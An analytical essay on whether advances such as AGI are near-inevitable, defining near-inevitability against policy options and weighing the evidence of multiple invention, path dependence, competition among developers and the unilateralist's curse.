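# Which Developments in Advanced AI Are Near-Inevitable, and How That Shapes Strategy

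## What makes a development near-inevitable rather than merely likely

People who write about advanced AI often call a development inevitable, meaning it will happen whatever any company, government or researcher decides. Usually they are referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though exact definitions vary. Sometimes they mean superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields, or something narrower, such as the automation of office work. Strategy depends heavily on whether they are right. Money and political effort spent trying to stop a development that nobody can stop would do more good in preparing for it, but people who wrongly believe a development is unstoppable may give up a choice they still have.

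Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the website of their company Mechanize, that AI agents that fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created". They say that in the long run, companies that build replacements will beat companies that build tools, because a tool needs a worker. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human workers.

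Nobody can test this claim or plan around it as it stands. The essay moves between predicting the creation of such agents and predicting the automation of virtually all jobs, and it gives no date for either. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans may cause delay, so they would count fifty years without such agents as delay, not refutation. (They treat human cloning this way, saying that it looks like a real counterexample but that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.) The essay also changes whose choices it is discussing. In the opening lines it is their own company, which can hasten the technology or wait for others to build it, but shortly afterwards it is humanity, which will build roughly the same things "regardless of what choices we make now". The essay does not list the options it has in mind, although a tax, a licensing rule and a worldwide ban with inspections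 would presumably have different effects.

A completed version might be that by the end of 2040, at least one company will sell AI agents that can do, without human help, nine in ten of the jobs Americans held in 2025, whatever the US government does within its legal powers. That may be false, but it is specific enough for people to argue about it and say what evidence would count.

### The definition

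Near-inevitability, then, is a relation between an event, a date, an actor and the options open to that actor. An event is near-inevitable for an actor if its probability of happening by the date stays above a high threshold under every one of those options. In symbols, for an event E, a date T, an actor with a set of options O, and a threshold t:

min over all o in O of P(E by T, if the actor takes option o) ≥ t

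The value of t is a convention, and 90% is adequate. Steerability, for a fixed event and date, is the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the actor's options can produce. Three invented cases show how near-inevitability and steerability can vary separately. They assume for simplicity that stricter policies always make the event less probable.

| Invented case | Probability under the least restrictive feasible policy | Probability under the most restrictive feasible policy | Gap | Verdict |
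|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 90% | 7 points | Near-inevitable |
| B | 97% | 30% | 67 points | Likely but steerable |
| C | 20% | 19% | 1 point | Unlikely and hardly steerable |

A forecaster who expects lax policy to continue would give about 97% in both A and B, so a policymaker couldn't tell from the forecast alone whether a strict policy would make a difference. Suppose the forecaster in case B thinks there is a 1% chance that the government adopts the strict policy and a 99% chance that it adopts the lax one. The overall forecast is then 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 96%. It is that high because the forecaster doubts that the government will adopt the strict policy, even though doing so would lower the probability to 30%. In case C, policy makes almost no difference to an event that is unlikely to happen.

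Even the 7-point reduction in case A can matter. If the event is a disaster, lowering its probability from 97% to 90% more than triples the chance of avoiding it, from 3% to 10%. An event can therefore be near-inevitable and still be worth making slightly less likely.

Whether a development counts as near-inevitable depends on which policies go into the set of options. Many developments will count if the set includes only policies that a government is likely to adopt, because those tend to be mild, but hardly any will if it includes everything physically possible, such as demolishing every chip factory on earth. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, argues that when we say a golfer could have holed a putt he missed, we credit him with an ability he had at the time, given that the putt was short, the wind was light and he was on form. By the same standard, a policy belongs in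 the set if the government has the power and the means to carry it out, however unlikely it is to do so. A treaty does not belong in the set of one government alone, because that government can propose a treaty but cannot sign for the other side.

### Unavoidable for whom?

In a passage that Steward quotes, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to talk of inevitable outcomes by asking, "Inevitable by whom?" That is a good question to ask about claims about AI.

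Suppose, again with invented figures, that if everyone carries on as before there is a 95% chance that somebody will train a model by the end of 2028 with ten times as much compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) as any training run so far. If an engineer at a frontier developer (a company training models at or near the highest capability yet reached) resigns in protest, the company hires someone else and the probability stays at 95%. If the company itself abandons its plans, the probability falls to 80%, because rivals may still go ahead but there is one fewer well-funded contender. If the American and Chinese governments agree to license all very large training runs and inspect each other's data centres, it falls to 25%. The event is therefore unavoidable for the engineer, partly avoidable for the company and avoidable for the two governments acting together.

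This is why the word "we" causes so much confusion in these debates. An outcome that none of ten companies can prevent alone may be one they can prevent together. Barnett and colleagues move from what their own company can prevent to what humanity can prevent. That step needs an argument, and theirs is mainly that competition makes anyone who holds back lose ground to those who don't.

### Three ideas that sound alike

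Causal determinism, in the version that Dennett uses and Steward takes from him, holds that at any instant only one future is physically possible. Dennett argued that avoidance is still possible in a fully determined world, although many people suppose that determinism would make everything inevitable. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. The starting pattern settles everything that follows, yet people can design patterns that deflect or destroy whatever would otherwise break them up.

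He put the contrast with fatalism more simply in *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with *Reason* magazine. A fatalist thinks that something will happen no matter what you do, while a determinist thinks that what happens depends on what you do, even if earlier causes settled what you would do. If you see a baseball flying at your head and duck, it misses you because you ducked.

Steward does not think this settles the matter. She says the word "inevitable" also has an impersonal sense, in which things simply had to go as they did. If only one future is physically possible, everything in it is inevitable in this sense. She seems right about the word, but the impersonal sense does not help with planning, because it cannot separate one development from another. If causal determinism is true, AGI's arrival would be inevitable if it happened, and so would a treaty between governments that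 prevented it. A planner has to ask instead what would follow from each available choice.

Technological determinism is a separate idea, a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, described how it fell out of favour in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Theorists such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had written about technology almost as if it had a will. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied the records of particular inventions and found that people with rival visions had shaped them through their choices. The bicycle, for example, could have taken a different shape. Dafoe thinks the constructivists were right about the details but wrong to dismiss the large patterns,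 which their methods were unsuited to studying. One such pattern is the steady growth in transistor density over decades, which no single decision can explain.

He argues that social systems sometimes push back against an effort with equal force and sometimes amplify it, so a person who wants to change history should learn which response to expect before choosing where to act. This view is not fatalistic, and it doesn't depend on any position on physics.

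### Whether, when, by whom and in what form

A claim of inevitability can be about whether a development will happen, when it will happen, who will do it first, or what form it will take, and people may be able to influence some of these more than others. A government might be unable to prevent AGI by 2100 but still able to decide whether it comes before 2035. Two companies might be so close that a capability is certain to be developed, but it is unclear which will develop it first. The form could remain undecided the longest. For instance, the first systems at some level of ability might run only on their developer's own machines, or they might be released as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

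Barnett and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They hold that the technologies, their order and their rough form are fixed, which is why they reject a future of AI tools that merely assist people. But they leave room for choice about timing, since they urge their readers to speed up development, which would make little sense if the date were fixed too.

The far future can be easier to predict than the near future. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives the example of a traveller. We may not know where she will be after one hour, but we can be confident that she will have reached her destination after five. He applies this idea to technology in his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide within physical laws and material constraints, as long as scientific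 and technological development does not effectively cease.

The argument is that neglecting a capability only delays it. Suppose funders ignore one for a century. Other research would continue, instruments would improve and general understanding would deepen, until either another line of work produced the capability indirectly or the direct route became so easy that it took only a tiny effort. A ban on a single technology would therefore have to hold for as long as science in general continued, even as it became easier to break.

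The conjecture predicts nothing if this condition fails. Extinction would end research, and so might a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. The condition covers research and development as a whole, so the conjecture would still apply if only AI work halted. A lasting halt could prove the conjecture false, though, and Bostrom allows for this possibility, in which people never develop a capability they could have developed, even though research continues. The conjecture would also be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach even with unlimited effort.

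The conjecture also does not make anything near-inevitable in the sense defined above, since it specifies no date or actor. Bostrom acknowledges that laws, institutions, chance and the order in which technologies arrive may change the results, and that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Someone could accept the whole conjecture and still think that the next thirty years of AI depend heavily on policy.

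### Necessity and probability

Writers on AI also differ in how strong a claim they make. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term "transformationalists" for those who expect AI to change society profoundly, and divide them into two groups. Strong transformationalists claim that this change is inevitable. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge announced in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming, after which machine intelligence would carry events beyond human understanding. He considered its arrival more certain than the process that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further and called it destiny. Fisher and Severini also place Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has described the coming future as "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI in this group.

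Weak transformationalists, of whom Bostrom is the main example, claim only that transformation is probable. Bostrom thinks humanity will probably be transformed if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence is feasible. He expects both conditions to hold but says that neither is guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini divide the sceptics in the same way. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts of their own and expect growth to level off. Strong sceptics, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast AI's effects more than about ten years ahead. Assuming that growth will level off is no safer than assuming it will continue forever. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a flattening curve to data from the early 2000s and expected internet use to settle at around 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and rising.

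Their classification is useful because it shows that a strong transformationalist has to prove, with certainty, that machine intelligence is feasible, that long-run trends will persist and that growth will stay exponential. But it sorts people by how confident they are, not by whether they think the outcome can be steered. Two weak transformationalists might disagree about nearly everything a government should do even though both put AGI by 2040 at 90%, one because she thinks no policy could stop it and the other because he thinks no government will try.

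The opposing argument has the same gap. In his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely responds to Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" by denying that any technology is inevitable, since all of it comes from human choices. This answers claims of necessity, but every development in case A also comes from human choices and is still 90% likely under the strictest policy available. Lovely needs to show that some actor has an option that would greatly lower the probability, and Barnett and colleagues need to show that nobody does. Rapid progress in AI cannot settle this, because hardly anyone with the power to stop it was trying to. Barnett and colleagues instead look for evidence in the history of invention, where they think discoveries arrive in an order that nobody chose.

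## Whether inventions arrive in a fixed order

In strategy games such as *Civilization*, players advance along a "tech tree", where they need some technologies before they can acquire others. Barnett and colleagues think real history follows a similar tree, which people discover rather than design. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. They conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses.

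People who think inventions arrive in a fixed order cite as evidence that separate people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that societies with no contact with each other have developed similar technologies, and that inventions appear soon after they become possible.

### What prerequisites settle

Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions depend on earlier ones. Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to draw the real technology tree. His chart, described in the magazine Asterisk, has over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 links between them. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that every link has a direction and no chain of links leads back to its start.

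But dependence alone allows many different orders. If two lines of invention have ten steps each, and each step requires only the one before it in its own line, the twenty inventions could arrive in 184,756 different orders. One society might complete the first line before starting the second, while another alternates between them. Real lines of research borrow from each other, which rules out many of these orders. Still, to conclude from prerequisites that there is one rough order, Barnett and colleagues also have to show that people take each step soon after it becomes possible.

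Inventions often don't arrive in a fixed order. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East developed about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Fortier-Dubois reports is an Italian painting of 1338. By then Europeans had been building mechanical clocks for a few decades. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, also came later than it could have. In a passage reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, the technology writer Brian Potter cites the historian Joan Bromberg, who noted that the maser's scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Potter's impression is that such waits are common.

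Barnett and colleagues give a much shorter gap for AI. They estimate that enough compute to train a GPT-4-level model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They infer the 2020 date from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue in a single sentence and don't show the calculation, so readers cannot check how many chips they counted or what share they assumed one company could have bought. "Available" is also imprecise, since a buyer willing to pay more could have assembled the same compute earlier. Even if the estimate is right, it is only one case, and the gap was decades for the maser and more than a thousand years for the hourglass.

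### How often inventors duplicate each other

The cases of simultaneous invention are more impressive. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937, according to Barnett and colleagues. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted filings to the patent office for nearly identical telephones.

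In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton generalized from cases like these. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him as writing that discoveries with a single discoverer are "the exception requiring distinctive explanation", and that every discovery could in principle be one of the "multiples", his word for things that several people find independently. The legal scholar Mark Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). He writes that two or more independent teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often come from accidents.

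It is hard to be sure that any two inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently did so only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Sometimes the influence leaves no trace. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) describes how half-formed ideas travel through a scientific community as gossip and casual remarks until they reach somebody who is ready to use them. Two people who pick up the same hint may each believe that they thought of the idea alone.

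A list of multiples doesn't show how common they are, even if every entry is genuine. Suppose that a thousand discoveries are ready to be made and that a thousand researchers each pick one at random. On average, 264 discoveries will have two or more finders, 368 will have exactly one, and 368 will have none. A historian who collects multiples will have a long and persuasive list, but to calculate a rate she would also have to count the 368 discoveries with one finder. She would then find that 42% of all discoveries made were multiples. Her records would still omit the 368 that nobody made, which matter most to the claim about a fixed order because they are steps that people could have taken but didn't.

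Researchers have tried to do better by starting from a whole population of ideas. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several of these attempts in science and patenting, shown in the first four rows below. The last row comes from Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), which looked for rival inventors of about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia list of historically important ones.

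| What the researchers counted | Sample | Share duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects on which a rival got there first | 1,947 academics, surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures that more than one team was solving, 1999–2017 | Nearly all structures in the field's shared database | 2.9% |
| New technical terms that two or more papers brought into evolutionary medicine in the same year, 2007–2011 | 3,488 terms | 5.6% |
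| US patents in formal disputes over who invented first, decided 1998–2014 | 1,329 disputes, set against 6.3 million patents | 0.02% |
| Major inventions of 1800–1970 that more than one inventor completed or nearly completed | About 190 inventions | 38% |

When the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked scientists about their current project, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes they were halfway through on average, which roughly doubles the risk over a whole project, to about 2.5%. In the same survey, 63% said they had been beaten at least once in their careers. These answers are compatible, because a scientist who takes on forty projects at that risk has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Scientists can therefore see being beaten as a normal part of the job even though most ideas have only one person working on them.

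Clancy thinks the figure for technical terms is too high, since one author may have used the same new word in several papers. The patent figure may be too low as a measure of how often people have the same idea, because inventors can search existing patents and drop a project that someone else has already claimed.

Potter's 38% is more than ten times the figures for scientific projects and proteins. It rises to 55% if he also counts serious attempts that failed and earlier descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. He includes the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, long before Bell Labs built one, though the materials of the time would almost certainly have stopped it from working. Part of the gap between his numbers and Clancy's therefore comes from his broader definition. Most of it probably comes from the importance of the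 inventions, since Potter looked only at ones that changed history, while the other samples consist mostly of minor work.

Other evidence suggests that important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who produced the protein figure, used facts that scientists knew before starting work to predict how many citations each structure would bring. Teams concentrated on the most promising structures, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

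This greatly affects what happens if somebody abandons an idea. If the chance that another person publishes it is p in any one year, the chance that nobody has published it after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 3% a year, the idea has a 54% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years, but at 10% a year the chance is only 12%. Clancy uses the 10% as a hypothetical figure. He concludes that the central ideas in a body of knowledge have plenty of backup discoverers, while more peripheral ones have few. He worries most about ideas whose importance nobody sees until later, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and he still found many multiples, though he calls this weak evidence.

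People know that advanced AI in general is important, so if one laboratory gave up on it, others would carry on. They might not pursue some unglamorous mathematical trick, even if it turned out to be necessary.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's claim with citation data. They used an index that compares the later papers citing a work alone (Nᵢ), those citing it together with its references (Nⱼ), and those citing only its references (Nₖ):

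D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

A high score means that later researchers cite the new work and stop citing what it built on. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and treated papers that had displaced the same predecessor as multiples. They found that some discoveries had far more finders than chance would predict, giving the distribution a long tail. If every discovery had an equal chance of attracting each researcher, as in the example of the thousand discoveries, the number of finders per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. The long tail fits Clancy's picture of researchers crowding onto promising problems.

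Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but their data cannot establish this. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. In a broader sample of high-scoring papers, about 38% did not share even a field label with the work they had supposedly displaced. Li and colleagues also began with successful papers, so they could not count breakthroughs that nobody made.

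### Research communities cut off from each other

Defenders of Merton have a good reply to the low percentages. Once somebody publishes a discovery, everyone else stops looking for it, so a potential second discoverer never appears in the record. *Progression of the Inevitable* (Kevin Kelly, 2009) quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who recalled dropping a set of questions after seeing other authors follow the same line. This must happen often. But Merton himself called his hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", and if every solitary discovery counts as an interrupted multiple, no record could count against the theory.

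A fairer test looks at researchers who could not read each other's work. The First World War split science into two camps, and citations to work from the other side fell by 85% as a share of the total. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that their topics grew less similar in each year of the war. The Cold War lasted much longer. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

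Kelly's best case for a fixed order comes from the Second World War, when six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked in secrecy on nuclear fission. All six derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a chain reaction will sustain itself. However, they had all started from the same published physics only a few years earlier, and they were pursuing the same enormously valuable goal. The case shows that competent people with the same knowledge and the same goal will probably take the same next step. The experience of Soviet and American mathematicians suggests that, on many topics, they would have diverged after fifty steps.

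### What the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common

Barnett and colleagues use Mexico as an example of a longer separation. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been separated from those of Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of octopuses and humans, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like design, and infer that many problems have only one efficient solution.

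The comparison between the Spanish and the Aztecs is evidence against the view that anything could have happened. But a list of similarities has the same fault as a list of multiples: it leaves out everything the two societies did not share. The Spanish had iron tools, ocean-going ships and wheeled carts, and the Aztecs had none of these. The Spanish also inherited zero from India by way of the Arab world, just as the Aztecs inherited much from earlier peoples of their region, so the comparison is between two halves of the world, which is a very small sample.

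*No True Scotland*, by the AI governance researcher Maas, collects cases in which premodern societies took unusual paths. Cahokia in North America became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing, and Pacific islanders learned to navigate with stick charts. Subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, which is similar in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. This last case challenges the claim by Barnett and colleagues that certain technologies and social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages".

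A determinist can answer that none of these was a proper technological civilisation. Maas considers the usual tests for one (impressive buildings, lasting art, the welfare of the people, resilience against rivals) and finds that each would exclude societies that clearly matter or include ones it was meant to keep out. He takes most seriously the idea that only the path to the Industrial Revolution counts. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism acts like a force field, giving technical change a more predictable direction than it had in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. If it was cheap coal, most earlier choices of technology were irrelevant, but if it was the printing press, a few of them were vital. Until historians settle this, nobody can say which societies were on the relevant path.

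He grants that we can learn more from recent societies than from ancient ones. His cases therefore show that people living under premodern conditions had more workable options than we might expect, but not that companies in a global market have as many. But a determinist who dismisses Cahokia as too remote to count as evidence of divergence would also have to dismiss the Aztecs as evidence of convergence, and Barnett and colleagues would then lose half of their historical case.

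The evidence is also biased towards what survives. Stone lasts, so we are bound to notice that many civilisations built in stone. In the second century, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down completely.

### How much depends on the path

In another essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that path dependence is strong, meaning that early events and choices greatly affect which technologies exist later. Most new technologies combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast. A hundred components can form 161,700 different groups of three, while a thousand can form about 166 million. People explore only a small and rather haphazard selection of these combinations. A few of the options they find gain an early lead, often by luck, and keep it because being ahead attracts money,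 skills and customers.

Clancy then argues that path dependence has limits. Perhaps only a few of the possible combinations are useful. The regularities of nature are the same for everybody, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Unlike biological evolution, inventors can also look ahead and aim for distant combinations that seem promising. Clancy concludes that policy can probably do a lot to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms will eventually appear in some form. He bases these judgements on several literatures and does not measure the overall strength of path dependence. If he is right, Barnett and colleagues are mostly correct about which broad technologies will exist but mostly wrong about the order in which they will arrive.

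Some critics of Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that small events can change the course of history. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had judged otherwise, a nuclear war might have halted technological progress for generations. Local circumstances can also determine what an invention leads to. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters while he needed a few dozen letters, and printing changed Europe much faster.

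These examples show that some events matter enormously, but not that small differences usually grow. If Bell had died in 1875, we would probably have had Gray's telephone. An accident changes the course of events when there is no replacement for what was lost, or when it damages the whole society that would have supplied one. Petrov's decision, unlike most laboratory accidents, was of the second kind.

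### The long wait for neural networks

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple units whose connections adjust as they learn from data. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 proving how little the simplest networks could do, and for years most of the money and prestige in AI went to programs that followed rules written by people. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Others had found the method before them, so it is also a multiple discovery. Neural networks still remained a minority approach until 2012, when one trained on two graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

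The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses this history to illustrate what she calls the hardware lottery, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not necessarily because it is the best idea. Most processors of the 1980s and 1990s were good at carrying out instructions one after another, which suited rule-based programs. Neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications at once, and the chips that could do this cheaply were made for video game graphics cards.

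A determinist can fairly say that this supports the tech tree, because neural networks lacked a prerequisite and took over once they had it. Maas suggests the hardware lottery as a possible case of one technology locking out another, but he adds that the lock-in was not permanent. One case can't show much, but this one fits Clancy's view that the major paradigms eventually arrive.

The date when neural networks took over, however, depended partly on when cheap parallel chips arrived, and nothing in the logic of AI research required them to arrive when they did. Neural networks might have taken over many years earlier if a government had paid for such chips in 1985, or many years later if video games had never become popular. Barnett and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 depends on the same accident, because Nvidia grew by selling graphics cards. Nobody knows whether neural networks are the best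 approach or only the best one for the chips we have. A method that runs badly on graphics cards would have trouble attracting funding today, even if it would do better on a machine nobody has built.

### Dates and designs under a fixed order

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the order, we can't infer dates from it. Oleg Losev made a working light-emitting diode in the Soviet Union in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in 1962. A similar delay could mean that AGI arrives in 2065 instead of 2030, which would matter a great deal to everyone alive now. A claim that a development is near-inevitable needs a date, so a fixed order can't establish it without further reason to think each step will follow quickly.

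A fixed order would also give more power to anyone who wanted to slow progress down. If a technology has one prerequisite that nothing can replace, delaying that prerequisite delays everything that depends on it. If many routes lead to the same technology, the order is not fixed, and blocking one route achieves little. Barnett and colleagues' image of a stream finding its way around every barrier fits a world of many routes better than it fits their tree.

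A fixed order would also leave the design of each invention open. Kelly, who believes in inevitability, thinks it applies only to inventions in the abstract. He thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, but a bulb with a carbonised bamboo filament was not. Of the six teams that derived the four-factor formula for nuclear chain reactions, four treated it only as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them built the atomic bomb.

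The more broadly we describe an invention, the more inevitable it will look. "Machines that do some intellectual work" is about as broad as "electric light", and it has already happened. It is much less clear that "AI agents that fully replace human workers" belongs to the trunk of the tree rather than to the branches, where Clancy expects choices to matter. We can't settle this from the history of invention, because we have no second, independent history of AI to compare with ours. Barnett and colleagues put it in the trunk because they expect companies that replace workers to outcompete companies that assist them. That is a claim about competition, and evidence about the order of discoveries neither supports nor undermines it.

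## How competition weakens one developer's decision to hold back

Barnett and colleagues expect companies that replace workers to drive out companies that only assist workers. Dafoe uses a general theory of this kind, military-economic adaptationism, to try to explain how technology could follow a predictable course even though people choose freely at every step.

His explanation starts with many states or companies, each free to adopt a new technology or refuse it. Some adopt it, for whatever reason. If it makes them richer or stronger, they gain customers, territory or influence at the expense of those that refused. The rest can then copy them or keep refusing and lose more power. Either way, adopters eventually hold most of the power. Nobody has to want this result, and some of the adopters may have hated the technology.

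Japan's rulers, for example, had tightly restricted foreign trade for over two hundred years when American steam warships arrived in 1853, and they had no navy that could turn the ships away. They signed treaties they disliked, and after 1868 a new government built railways, telegraph lines and a modern army within a generation. The government chose to build them, but the alternative was probably domination by countries that already had them.

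In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad make a similar argument about technology in general. Most states rely on technology invented elsewhere, and leaders push harder for its adoption when they fear that other countries could attack or coerce them. This fits the copying step in Dafoe's account. But a government deciding whether to race towards AGI has to guess what it would be getting, unlike one copying a technology already in use, such as the railway.

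Dafoe thinks determinism holds better at large scales than at small ones. A few refusals make little difference across the whole world over a century, because countries that refuse a technology either change their minds or lose influence. But within one company over five years, the chief executive's decision may determine what gets built. The effects of competition also take time. A company that gave up AI agents today might lose most of its customers within ten years, but it could use those years to influence laws, standards and its rivals.

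The theory also depends on the technology giving its users an advantage. Dafoe treats the theory as a special case of a broader one, in which other social pressures, as well as military and economic ones, affect which technologies survive. If courts and customers penalised a dangerous product heavily enough, competition would drive the companies that sold it out of business.

### Vinge's argument about superintelligence

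Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, applied similar reasoning to superintelligence. He wrote that if it can happen, it will, even if every government in the world is terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Fisher and Severini point out that he had not appealed to competition when he announced the singularity ten years earlier.

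Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he also considered that it might never arrive. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, he wrote, the hardware of the time might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and progress might level off before any machine surpassed human intelligence.

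Vinge's argument is strongest against a ban by one country, because its rivals could carry on. But he was imagining a world in which all governments are afraid. If they all enforce a ban, the "someone else" has to be a government that cheats or a group that hides from every government. Whether either could succeed depends on how much equipment the project needs. It would be easy to hide if a few desktop computers were enough, and very hard if it took a data centre that used as much electricity as a city. He doesn't discuss this when he makes the argument, so he doesn't show that a worldwide ban would fail.

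He also expected competition to defeat safety rules, because he thought any rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and competitors would favour the more dangerous version. But he said people are free to set the singularity's initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger.

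### The arithmetic of many developers

How much one developer can achieve by holding back depends on how many others could go ahead. Suppose that n developers are each able to build some dangerous system, and that each independently decides to do so with probability p. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, each developer will probably hold back. But with five developers there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, and with twenty the chance is 98.8%. If a campaigner persuades one of the five to give up the project, the chance falls by 8 points to 59%. Persuading one of the twenty lowers it by only 0.3 points. With a threshold of 90%, once there are twelve developers the project is near-inevitable whatever any one of them decides, because there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other eleven goes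 ahead.

These figures assume that developers decide independently, but real developers watch each other closely. Suppose one of the five drops out and the other four, seeing less competition, each raise their p to 24%. The total goes back up to 67%, so the withdrawal achieves almost nothing. If its example instead makes the others more cautious and their p falls to 15%, the total drops to 48%. A developer considering holding back should therefore care at least as much about how its rivals will respond as about its own contribution.

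Even an unreliable agreement can do far more. Suppose twenty developers sign one that has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each developer's p falls to 1%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 18%. If it collapses, the chance is 98.8%, as before. The average is about 58.5%, 40 percentage points lower than with no agreement.

The chance that at least one developer goes ahead is also lower when their decisions depend on the same thing. If all twenty decisions depend on a single fact, such as whether one supplier will sell them chips, then either everyone goes ahead or nobody does. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 20%, compared with 98.8% if the developers decide independently.

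### Developers who all mean well

A harmful project can go ahead without any greed or rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of agents who care only about the common good. Each can undertake an initiative alone, and does so if she judges that it would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly judge that the initiative would be harmful, the one who most overestimates its value may go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

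In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value V* plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one is:

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of making it. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

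One of their historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone, by enough that the group no longer acts too often. One way to follow it is to estimate what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because only then does your own decision change the outcome. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should do so whenever she estimates the initiative's value to be above zero, but if four people could each act, each should do so only when her estimate is above 1.

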